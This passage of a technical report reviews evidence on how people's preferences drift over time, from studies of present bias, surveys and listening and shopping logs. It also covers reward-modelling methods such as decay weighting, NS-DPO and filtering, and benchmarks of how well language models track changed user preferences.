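Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any account must contain a description of the behavior, and the accounts in the previous paragraph are hardly longer than that description. A more sensible account, in which the person values their health but has some present bias, takes longer to describe. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an account that is about as simple but attributes the opposite preferences to the person.

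They conclude that a method needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot provide. Asking the person doesn't avoid this, because the person's answers are also behavior, and treating them as sincere and accurate is another assumption.

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity depends on the programming language. They accept that the sensible account would be the shortest in some languages, and they call their simplicity results semi-formal. But nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, so this reply weakens their argument without showing how to find the right account.

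Other replies accept the conclusion and propose assumptions. Researchers could assume that people are close to rational apart from noise, or learn how people plan from cases where the reward is already known. They could also treat biases as an efficient use of limited thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this last approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

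They see more promise in the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share the necessary assumptions. This agreement gives Evans and colleagues a good reason to compare their program with human judges, even though the judges might be wrong. It also narrows the problem, because hardly anyone would believe that the person hates chocolate and reliably chooses what they hate. The question is usually which of a few ordinary explanations is right.

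### Which extra data help?

The table shows what three of those explanations predict about the person who planned to eat fruit but took chocolate. New information acts like drift if it stays relevant, and like a taste shock if it concerns only that day.

| Evidence | Present bias | Drift toward chocolate | Taste shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice made on the day for a week later | Fruit | Chocolate | Fruit |
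| Average value of fruit over chocolate on the day, compared with in advance | Lower | Lower | The same |
| Paying in advance to rule out chocolate | Yes, if they expect to give in | Only if they foresee the drift and oppose it | No |
| Forecast of their own choices | Too much fruit, if naive | Too much fruit, if they don't foresee the drift | Right on average |

**Choices at varied delays.** An easy way to test for drift is to ask the person, just after they have taken the chocolate, what they want for next week. *Time Preferences* describes an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Tastes are unlikely to drift in so short a time, although people may doubt that the later juice will arrive.

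Knowing how strong each preference is helps distinguish present bias from taste shocks. Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking, both in advance and on the day, how much the person would pay to get the snack they prefer. Suppose that in advance they would pay $1 to have fruit rather than chocolate. On the day, they would pay $1 for chocolate 80% of the time and $5 for fruit 20% of the time. Their average on the day is then only 20 cents in favor of fruit, whereas a time-consistent person who correctly foresaw their moods would still average $1. This test works only if money is worth the same to the person whatever their appetite, which is more plausible if the amounts are small and they pay well after the snack. Unforeseen drift can also lower the average, so the researcher should still ask what the person wants for next week.

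In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) paid people to transcribe strings of characters over three days. Participants chose how many tasks to do on the same day and on later days at various wages, and predicted some of their later choices. They chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day but predicted a difference of only 10%. The researchers estimated a β for effort of 0.70 to 0.79, while participants' forecasts implied that they expected 0.80 to 0.88. Three days leaves little time for drift, but over a year a wrong forecast may only mean that someone's life changed unexpectedly.

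**Demand for commitment.** In the example at the start of this section, a present-biased person who expects to give in would pay to make chocolate unavailable, because they prefer fruit when choosing in advance. Someone who only has cravings would rather keep both options. They would get 8 from chocolate on days of craving and 7 from fruit on other days, an average of 7.5, whereas committing to fruit would give them 7.

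However, demand for commitment is a poor measure of the strength of present bias. Naive people see no need to commit, and others may decline for the reason Strotz gave, to keep their options open. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their present bias reduced their demand for commitment. Other people may commit by mistake. Strack and Taubinsky show that even data on both commitment and reversals don't determine β. People who foresee drift may also bind themselves, so demand for commitment can show that a person expects to disagree with their later self, but not why.

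**The timing of task completion.** Someone who finishes a task at the last minute may have been procrastinating or waiting for an easier day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) compares two people who have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent, and the other is present-biased (β = 0.8) and knows it. If the hassle of paying varies from day to day in slightly different ways for each person, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5%.

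Heidhues and Strack prove that β can't be identified from timing alone if the chance of finishing a task still undone never falls as the deadline approaches. For a sophisticated or fully naive person, any such pattern is consistent with any β under some distribution of daily costs. The result holds even without drift, because they assume that costs come from the same distribution every day. Assuming the wrong distribution can also bias the estimate. In one example, the person is time-consistent (β = 1), but common wrong guesses about the distribution's shape produce estimates of β from 0.56 to 0.82.

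It helps to know how much the person would pay each day to have someone else do the task immediately. As the deadline approaches, the chance of an easier day quickly loses its value, but the wish to put off an unpleasant task does not. In the same example, if the researcher already knows δ, five days of such data narrow β only to between 0.82 and 1.28, while 20 days determine it closely.

Economists who model repeated choices often rely on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some factor affects what a person expects later but not what they experience now. Suppose a language app offers a bonus, payable in a month, for finishing a lesson on randomly chosen days. If the bonus doesn't make the lesson any less tedious, its effect on whether people finish shows how much weight they give to a reward a month away. Varying the delay would reveal more of the discount function. Repeating the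 offers every few months could help show whether the lessons had become more or less appealing.

Such restrictions are not always enough. Heidhues and Strack note that their task satisfies several that economists commonly use, yet a researcher still cannot determine β from timing without knowing the shape of the cost distribution. Observing the same person in different environments can help more. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, cite an earlier result that two suitably different environments can be enough to determine a reward when the researcher knows the discount rate. They also give conditions under which an investor's saving and spending reveal both what the investor values and how much weight they put on each date. But their model assumes that the investor acts optimally and that neither the values nor the weights change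 over time, so it excludes drift.

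## How much do preferences change over months and years?

Assuming that a person's tastes stay fixed does little harm over an afternoon but could do a lot over five years. How long the assumption stays safe depends on how fast preferences drift, and there is little good evidence on this. Most studies that ask people what they want last days or weeks. The longer records come mostly from shops and music services, and they show what people bought or played, which is not quite the same as what they wanted.

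### Drift, noise and passing states

Suppose a person rates how much they like spicy food on a scale from 1 to 7, and again later. The two ratings may differ because of noise (they ticked the wrong box), a passing state (they had an upset stomach) or drift.

These causes depend differently on the time between the ratings. Noise is as large after ten minutes as after ten years. Passing states add to the difference for the first few days and then stop adding to it, because by then the person's two moods have nothing to do with each other. Drift keeps adding. If it moves in small, unpredictable steps, the average squared difference between ratings *h* months apart, for gaps longer than a mood lasts, is

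D(h) = 2N + 2S + gh

N is the variance of the noise, S is the variance of passing states, and g is the variance that drift adds each month. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for both N and S, and 0.1 for g.

| Time between ratings | Noise | Passing states | Drift | Total | Drift's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Two weeks | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 2% |
| One year | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 38% |
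| Five years | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 75% |

With these values, a researcher who compared ratings two weeks apart would find plenty of change, but almost none of it would be drift. To measure drift, researchers need to know how much answers vary over a short time and compare ratings far enough apart for drift to exceed that variation.

### Ratings before and after planned events

Li and colleagues ran a survey of everyday preferences so that the simulated users in HorizonBench would change at a realistic rate. Over 13 weeks, 160 people answered seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences about matters such as food, exercise, risk and planning, and predicted their ratings in the later surveys. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they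 had done it and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

The researchers count an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings shifted by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had taken place or were under way, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), though this share depends heavily on the threshold.

| Smallest move that counts | Events in which two to five ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that did, in those events | Average size of those moves |
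|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

Some ratings would have moved anyway, and the 17.5% has no baseline to account for this because it covers only events that took place. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points by accident, about 17.5% of events would pass the test even if nobody's preferences had changed.

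Noise that is bell-shaped and equally large for every rating doesn't fit the whole table, though. Enough of it to produce the 17.5% at three points would produce about 70% at two points, but the survey's figure was 45.7%. So the large moves were concentrated. This could be because a minority of events really changed what people wanted, or because a minority of participants answered carelessly.

The dataset includes two sets of ratings that could serve as baselines. The first covers preferences tied to events that participants had delayed or cancelled, which Li and colleagues left out of their main estimate. If these ratings changed as often as those tied to events that took place, the events themselves probably had little effect. The comparison is imperfect because someone may cancel a hiking trip because they have lost interest in hiking. The second set covers the 52 recurring preferences,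 which participants rated in every survey regardless of what they had been doing.

Participants also chose preferences that they expected a new experience to affect, so the survey measured change where it was most likely. Having named those preferences, they may have felt obliged to report a change. Two weeks is too short to establish drift, because someone just back from a packed festival may dislike crowds for a while and then stop minding them. Later surveys repeated the event-related questions, so researchers can check which changes lasted.

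The sample was also narrow. All but one of the participants were known to be between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The survey gives a reasonable setting for a simulator, which is what Li and colleagues wanted it for, but the 17.5% figure does not measure how fast preferences drift.

### Simplification or inconsistency?

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues has a better check on noise. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions and changed 6 to 20% of their answers to the repeated pairs. That range combines changes within a session and between sessions, so it mixes noise with slower changes.

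People changed their answers least on pairs where seven features favored one patient and one feature favored the other. They changed them more when the case was close, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. The researchers see this as evidence that the changes were not just random. But a Bradley-Terry model with fixed rewards also predicts more changes on close cases, so someone can think hard, have stable preferences and still give different answers to a difficult case.

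To look for slower change, they fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs, beyond what chance would produce. Noise alone should lower agreement equally, however far apart the sessions were. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which suggests some drift, but the correlation was only −0.12 and the study lasted two weeks at most. People whose sessions were further apart had also often judged more cases in between, so practice could explain the decline too.

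The researchers distinguish simplification from inconsistency by measuring how complicated each person's rule was in each session. If p_k is the share of the total weight that the person's model puts on feature k, the entropy of the rule is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 for someone who decides by a single feature and ln 8, or about 2.08, for someone who weighs all eight equally. It falls over time if a person simplifies, but inconsistency alone gives no reason to expect a fall. The researchers split participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were.

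| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Rule across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started more complicated and became simpler |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Stayed complicated, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Stayed complicated, while the weights shifted a lot |

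The 196 people with more stable answers tended to simplify. The 55 people whose answers varied while their models stayed the same seem to have answered inconsistently rather than changed their preferences.

The largest group, with 153 people, is harder to interpret. Their shifting weights could mean they were changing their minds, but random answers also produce unstable weights when a model has only 60 answers to learn from. They decided faster than the group of 55, which suggests less careful answers. But in three out of four tests, a model trained on one of their sessions predicted their later answers less well as more questions went by, whereas constant noise would have made the predictions equally poor throughout. The group probably includes both people whose preferences changed and people who answered carelessly.

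Even when someone has clearly simplified how they choose, relying on just one or two features, they may have done so because they were tired or because they thought the matter through and decided what counts. A reward model should probably ignore the effects of tiredness and follow the considered view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone which explanation applies to a particular person, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too.

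### How much of what people write is a passing state?

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a person's psychological expression online is stable. The researchers took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from three different communities. A language model scored every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. About 27% of the variance in the scores was between people and 73% was between posts by the same person, so the researchers concluded that context matters two to three times as much as stable differences between people.

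Most of the 27% comes from having only three posts per person. Suppose people do not differ at all, and each post's score is a random draw with a variance of 1. The average of three posts would still vary between people, with a variance of 1/3. Counting that as variance between people gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is probably too high for this reason. A follow-up with the same data, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), corrected for the error and found that only about 1% of the variance in five major personality traits lay between people.

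People may have a more stable character than the within-person share suggests, because that share includes every error in the scoring, and the errors appear to be large. Harry and colleagues extracted features from the posts in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. They also deliberately picked posts from different communities, and anyone will sound different in a forum about depression than in one about personal finance. The comparison is between settings, not months, so it provides no evidence about drift.

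It does suggest how little one message may reveal about the person who wrote it. If a share ρ of the variance lies between persons, the average of n messages has a reliability of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If reliability were 1, people's averages would differ only because of stable differences between the people. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 11 messages per person if ρ is 0.27, but about 400 if ρ is 0.01. An engineer who compares two months with a few dozen messages each could easily mistake a run of odd messages for a change in the person.

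### Purchases and plays

The same mistake is easy to make with shopping records. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) measured drift in the Amazon reviews of 99,355 people, covering electronics, clothing, shoes and jewelry. It compared the mix of product categories in adjacent months, scoring 0 if the mixes were identical and 1 if they had no category in common. The average score was 0.795. The paper also found that 92.2% of the items in a given month were new to the person, and concluded that nearly everyone's preferences keep evolving.

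But a person whose tastes never change can produce the same figure. Suppose they like five categories equally and each month review one item from a category chosen at random. Adjacent months match a fifth of the time, scoring 0, and differ the rest of the time, scoring 1, so the average is 0.8. Some Amazon records may well be that sparse, since Bae included anyone with at least five interactions. New items are also weak evidence of changing tastes, because someone who has just bought a laptop rarely needs the same laptop again.

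When Bae removed the division into months from the recommender, its rankings got only 1.6% worse. If the monthly differences were mostly drift, the dates would probably have helped more, although the recommender may have used them poorly. A direct check would be to shuffle each person's reviews among their active months many times and recalculate the score each time. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled scores would be evidence of change over time.

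Music logs are much denser. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) studied a year of listening by 4,070 users of the streaming service Deezer and sorted the tracks into 128 clusters that roughly correspond to genres. They used the first six months as a baseline. In the next week, people played music from about 7 to 8.5 clusters that were new to them, depending on how interested they said they were in unfamiliar styles. The count excludes tracks a person played only once all year, so these were not just songs they tried and rejected.

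That is a lot of novelty, but a person can discover a kind of music without their taste changing. They may have liked it for years and listened to it elsewhere, or they may never have heard it but would have liked it if they had. Even half a year of daily behavior leaves out much of what a person enjoys.

People's declared interest in unfamiliar music was also nearly unrelated to how fast their mix of music changed, with correlations of 0.02 or less. Those with more interest did have more varied tastes.

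*Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (Marey, Laclau and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 Deezer listening histories covering 17 months. A significant share of the change from one period to the next came from genres that appeared or disappeared, rather than from changes in how much people played the genres they kept. But a genre that appears can be one the person used to play. When the researchers tried to predict which genres would appear next, they chose from genres the person had played before and then dropped. One period without a genre is therefore weak evidence that the person has stopped liking it, since people may drop a genre for part of the year, as they do with Christmas music every January.

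### Older work on acquired tastes

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's tastes are stable and only their experience changes, as Li and colleagues recount. On this view, a person who comes to love opera has the same tastes as before but has learned to get more out of opera. A reward model could represent this with one fixed reward if its inputs included the person's experience. Without that input, the person's preferences will appear to drift in the log.

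Earlier studies reviewed by Moscati and colleagues found that people like a piece of music more as it becomes familiar, up to a point, and then like it less. The Deezer users' listening fits the idea of an acquired taste. They tended to enter a new cluster through popular tracks, then move over the next few tracks toward music that was less popular and more typical of the genre. These trends were weak, with correlations of −0.11 and −0.15, and people are most likely to come across popular tracks first anyway.

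In 2013, Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec looked for acquired tastes in online reviews. On beer sites, beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experienced reviewers did, and rated almost all strong ales lower. Some of this difference may reflect who keeps reviewing, since a person who writes about hundreds of beers was perhaps never a typical beginner.

Yehuda Koren's 2009 analysis of Netflix ratings suggests that temporary effects can look like changes in preference. Koren modeled both gradual changes in how generously a person rated films and effects specific to a single day, and the single-day effects improved predictions more. Average ratings across the site also jumped in early 2004. Koren suggested that Netflix might have improved its recommendations or changed the labels on its rating scale, either of which is more plausible than a sudden change in everyone's taste.

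### Can people predict their own preferences?

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people are bad at predicting how much they will change, which suggests that asking them is a poor substitute for measuring drift over years. Across studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, participants said they had changed more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see their favorite band from ten years earlier perform now.

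The studies compare predictions with memories, and people may exaggerate how much they used to differ. For personality, the researchers checked this against a panel study that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart. The real changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. The researchers had no such check for favorite bands and foods.

A statistical objection is more serious. Suppose a person rates jazz 4 and thinks that in ten years they are equally likely to rate it 2 or 6. They are certain that their rating will change by two points, yet their best single guess is still 4. Anyone who compares that guess with the outcome will conclude that they failed to foresee any change, although they correctly foresaw its size. People who don't know which way they will change should make predictions that look too stable.

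This objection doesn't explain the concert prices. Someone who knows that their tastes may change should pay less for a distant concert by a current favorite, because their liking for the band has more room to fall than to rise. But a band that was popular ten years ago may also be past its best, so the $80 may reflect more than changed tastes. The illusion is probably real for some preferences, though smaller than the original comparisons suggest.

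George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had already proposed a precise form of the error in 2003. Under projection bias, a person's forecast of how much they will like something lies between their current liking and their true future liking:

forecast = (1 − α) × future liking + α × current liking

If α is 0, the forecast is right. If α is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

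Li and colleagues note that their survey can test for projection bias, since people predicted their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. The bias would make predicted ratings change less than reported ones, but so would noise and unpredictable drift, even if the forecasts were as good as possible. A fairer test would use changes that people could have foreseen. Suppose that first-time campers raise their rating of the outdoors by an average of 1 point, but had predicted an average rise of 0.5. Noise largely cancels out in averages over many people, so this would suggest an α of about 0.5.

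Errors of this kind matter for standing instructions like Alice's, because people who expect their tastes to stay the same have little reason to put an end date on what they tell an assistant.

### What assistant logs can show

Evidence about people who use AI assistants is thinner still. Two large public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each contain about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 internet addresses, or about five per address. Even these few may not come from the same person, since families share addresses and a phone's address can change. Researchers can use such collections to study how requests in general change from month to month, but not whether individuals change. If more users ask for blunt feedback in June than in March, the extra requests may come from new users who always liked blunt feedback.

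A long log from one person would still be hard to interpret, because it mostly records what they needed help with. Someone who asks about mortgages in March and curtains in June has probably bought a house, and may want the same things from an assistant as before. People also stop asking about a problem once it is solved.

Instructions about how to answer are more useful, because they apply to any topic. If someone asks for short answers in dozens of conversations over a year, and then asks for detailed ones in dozens more, their preference has probably drifted. But people rarely repeat an instruction that an assistant already follows, and they have even less reason to if it remembers past conversations. The log may then contain a preference from a year ago and nothing to confirm that it still holds. Li and colleagues simulated their conversations because real ones do not record when or why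 a preference changed.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for datasets that follow the same people's conversations with chatbots over long periods. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. These trials can combine logs with questionnaires, and random assignment helps show whether the chatbot caused a change. But some participants drop out, and those who remain may speak differently because they know researchers are recording their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that estimating a person's traits from their text is at best a weak substitute for a validated questionnaire. The poor agreement between the two sets of Reddit scores supports that warning.

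A company could measure drift in what people want from an assistant without an enormous log. It could ask volunteers the same ten questions about how they like the assistant to answer, twice on the same day, again a week later, and then every three months for several years. Differences between the two same-day responses would measure noise, and differences after a week would also reflect most passing moods. If the responses kept moving further from the first ones after that, the volunteers' preferences would be drifting.

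## How can a reward model keep up with a changing person?

When preferences drift, old choices become worse evidence of what a person wants now. But discarding them leaves fewer choices to learn from, and the recent ones are just as affected by noise and passing moods. Every method of tracking preferences compromises between these problems and relies on assumptions about how people change.

### Windows and decay

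The simplest method is a sliding window, which fits the reward only to recent choices, such as those from the past three months. It assumes that preferences barely change within the window and that older choices are useless. Exponential down-weighting keeps every choice but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, below 1, for each month that passes. It assumes that evidence becomes less relevant at a steady rate, even if the person moved abroad one month and changed nothing the next.

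Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, work out the compromise for a preference that moves by a constant amount g each period. If σ² is the variance of the noise in one measurement, then at period T the average of all T − 1 earlier measurements has an expected squared error of

(T/2)²g² + σ²/(T − 1)

The first term comes from measurements being out of date and the second from noise. Using only the latest measurement gives g² + σ², because that measurement is nearly up to date but very noisy. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for twelve monthly measurements with a noise variance of 1.

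| Estimate of next month's preference | Squared error if g = 0.1 | Squared error if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve months | 0.51 | 3.89 |
| Decay with γ = 0.7 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Average of the last three months | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Last month only | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Straight line through all twelve months, extended | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The average of the whole year easily beats the latest month when drift is slow, but it is by far the worst choice when drift is faster. The straight line does well in both columns because the example assumes that drift follows a straight line. It would do badly for someone who takes up running in spring and drops it in autumn.

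*LATTE* also tested these methods on Amazon reviews of books, films and music. A language model wrote a person's next review from a compressed summary of their past ones, and the result was scored from 0 to 1 for overlap with the real review. Averaging the whole history scored 0.219, averaging the last eight reviews 0.223, and exponential decay 0.231. Subtracting what similar reviewers had written about the same product helped more, because much of the difference between one review and the next comes from the product. After this correction, the plain average (0.240) beat the latest review alone (0.222), and a small network trained to forecast the next review from the whole sequence did best (0.259).

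Old data can still be valuable. Koren tried using exponential decay to give older Netflix ratings less weight. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with no decay.

Bae's recommender summarizes each month of a person's shopping, computes how the summary changes from month to month, and uses the direction of change to predict where the person's tastes are heading. It tied with the best existing method, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641 on the main measure of ranking quality. Removing the training term that favors a steady direction made no difference (0.0644). The recommender beat that method among people whose purchases changed most and those whose purchases changed least, but did worse among everyone in between. If its strength were tracking drift, its advantage should have been greatest among those who changed most. Bae warns that it may serve people with seasonal tastes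 badly, since someone who buys coats in winter and sandals in summer keeps reversing direction.

### Training a language model on dated preferences

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of replies without fitting a separate reward model. It treats the language model's own probabilities as a reward. If the model gives reply *a* a probability π(a), and gave it π₀(a) before this training, the reward of *a* is

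r(a) = τ ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

where τ is a constant. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a decay factor to the training loss and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO:

L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ(r(a) − r(a′))

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. Here *a* is the reply the person chose, *a′* is the one they rejected, *t* is the time of the choice, *T* is the present, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Except for the γ factor, this is the Bradley-Terry penalty from the start of the report. With γ = 0.95, a comparison with an exponent of 50 counts 8% as much as the newest one.

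For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model's expected reward can fall below the best achievable under present preferences. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods achieve the square root when preferences don't drift, so they need only 4 times as much. The proof requires comparisons from every period and a known ceiling on total drift, which no one has measured for a real person's preferences. The ceiling also sets γ, so that the model forgets old data faster when more drift is possible.

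The experiments used simulated drift over 100 time steps. In a small artificial problem, NS-DPO and a sliding window both ended up much more accurate than ordinary DPO. The window reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training. NS-DPO's final results were similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one dataset, answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from typical American ones to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt did not help much. In other datasets, the preferences switched abruptly from one scoring model's judgments to another's. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 percentage points when most judgments flipped and the switch came late, leaving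 few examples of the new preferences. When preferences did not drift, the methods did equally well.

These results show that decay works when drift is large and recent, but they probably overstate how well it would work on a real log. For one group of datasets, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which an engineer would not normally know. The tests also scored every method on the newest preferences alone, so forgetting the old ones could lower a method's score only if they still helped to predict the new ones. Son and colleagues write that they treat present preferences as the most important.

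### A decay rate also gives past selves a weight

In the example from the start of the report, a person picked A in 270 of 300 choices in January and in 20 of 100 choices in July. Suppose an engineer fits one reward to this log at the end of July and multiplies the weight of each choice by γ for every month of its age. The January choices are six months old, so each has a weight of γ⁶.

| Monthly γ | Weight of a January choice | Weighted share for A | Reward gap (A minus B) | Recommends |
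|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72.5% | 0.97 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 63.0% | 0.53 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 50.8% | 0.03 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 38.3% | −0.48 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 23.1% | −1.20 | B |

The recommendation flips when a January choice counts a quarter as much as a July one, which happens at a γ of about 0.79. At that rate, a choice loses half its weight every three months.

An engineer would normally choose γ by testing which value best predicts choices not used to fit the model. Suppose the person picks A 60% of the time in August. The best γ is then 0.87, which gives January choices a weight of 0.44, and the model recommends A. If they pick A 45% of the time instead, the best γ is 0.76, the weight is 0.19, and the model recommends B. If they pick A 20% of the time, as in July, the model predicts best when it ignores January.

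This procedure treats a January choice only as evidence about August, which is right if the aim is to predict August. But γ also determines how much weight the January self gets when the two selves disagree, and the engineer may never have considered that question. When γ is tuned for prediction, the more a person has changed, the less weight their earlier self tends to get. A γ near 1 predicts best if the person's tastes never change, but then earlier and later choices lead to the same recommendations, so giving the past self full weight makes no difference.

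People often want a reward model to give more weight to their recent behavior. A music service should play what someone likes now, and few adults feel bound by what they wanted at ten. But consider Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. If she orders fast food often enough, a decaying average will eventually discount her instruction and favor the later Alice over the earlier one. Someone might defend that result, but they would have to argue about whose judgment should count, which is more like arguing for a voting rule than testing predictive accuracy.

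### Breaks and hidden states

Change-point detection looks for dates on which a person's preferences shifted abruptly, then fits a separate reward to each stretch between them. It compares how probable the log is with and without a break. The January and July log is about 10³⁸ times as probable under two rewards as under one, so a detector would almost certainly find the change. Adding a break never worsens the fit, so the method must require a minimum improvement before it accepts one. Otherwise it would find breaks in noise, especially if it tries every date in the year.

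The method assumes that preferences are stable between breaks, so it suits a change of job better than a slowly fading interest. It can also mistake a passing state for a lasting change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personal assistants, tracks 1,554 cases of a user's interest in some category. In 77% of them the user kept coming back, in 13% the interest faded, and in 8% it grew into a new focus. A sudden burst of activity was harder to classify, because it could be a short-term need, curiosity about some event, or the start of a lasting interest, and often the only way to tell is to wait.

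A filter can track a changing preference without committing to a date for the change. It treats the person's preference as a hidden state and assigns probabilities to several explanations of their behavior. Before each new choice, it allows for some chance that the preference has changed. After the choice, it raises the probability of the explanations under which that choice was likely.

Suppose the filter compares two explanations. Either the person still has their January tastes and picks A 90% of the time, or they now have their July tastes and pick A 20% of the time. The filter starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of January. A choice of B is eight times as likely under July tastes (80% against 10%), so three choices of B in a row raise the probability of July tastes from 1% to 84%. If the person then picks A, that probability falls to 53%.

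The filter adapts this quickly only if it always allows for a chance that tastes have changed. If it had treated tastes as fixed all year, the 300 choices in January would have outweighed the 100 in July, and it would still assign a probability near 1 to the person preferring A. The assumed chance of change therefore has much the same effect as γ and raises the same question about past selves.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. Its system keeps five plain-English explanations of the user's choices, such as a preference for concise implementation details. A language model scores how well each candidate reply fits each explanation, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability of the user's actual choice. The system skips exchanges that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings, and in one dataset it skipped about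 half of all exchanges. It also keeps what the user wants in the current conversation separate from a longer-term memory, which it updates when the conversation ends.

After 20 exchanges, the system predicted real users' choices between replies with 61% accuracy, against 54% for a running summary of their preferences. On simulated users, it scored 38% against 30%. Its accuracy on real users fell to 51% when it no longer skipped uninformative exchanges, and to 55% without gradual updates to long-term memory. But the tests covered only about 25 exchanges per person, so they are better evidence about switching topics than about drift over a year.

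The memory also favors the latest conversation heavily. Shen and colleagues set the share that a new conversation contributes to the stored weights at

(1 − e^−m) √(1 − H)

where m is the number of informative exchanges and H is 0 if all the probability ends up on one explanation and 1 if it is spread evenly. Three informative exchanges that all point the same way would therefore replace 95% of an explanation's stored weight. Separate storage by topic limits the damage, but within a topic, one clear conversation can outweigh months of earlier ones.

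### How well do language models keep up?

An assistant built on a language model can also work from the conversation history, with no explicit rule for weighting old messages. HorizonBench tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). In one example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never states the new preference. Each question offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

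Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, which removed questions where the right reply looked best even without it.

When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. They answered about 25% of questions correctly when the preference had changed and 28% when it had not. So the models do fail to update, but most of the difficulty has other causes. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, even in a test without preference drift, models follow preferences less well as histories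 grow longer and users express themselves less directly.

A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the parts of the history about the old preference, the life event, and any later signs of the new preference. These conversations still did not state the change outright.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
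| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help these newer models, so finding the right ones was not their main obstacle. Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that they had trouble inferring a new preference from an event. Even when told of the change, GPT-6 Astra missed about half the questions.

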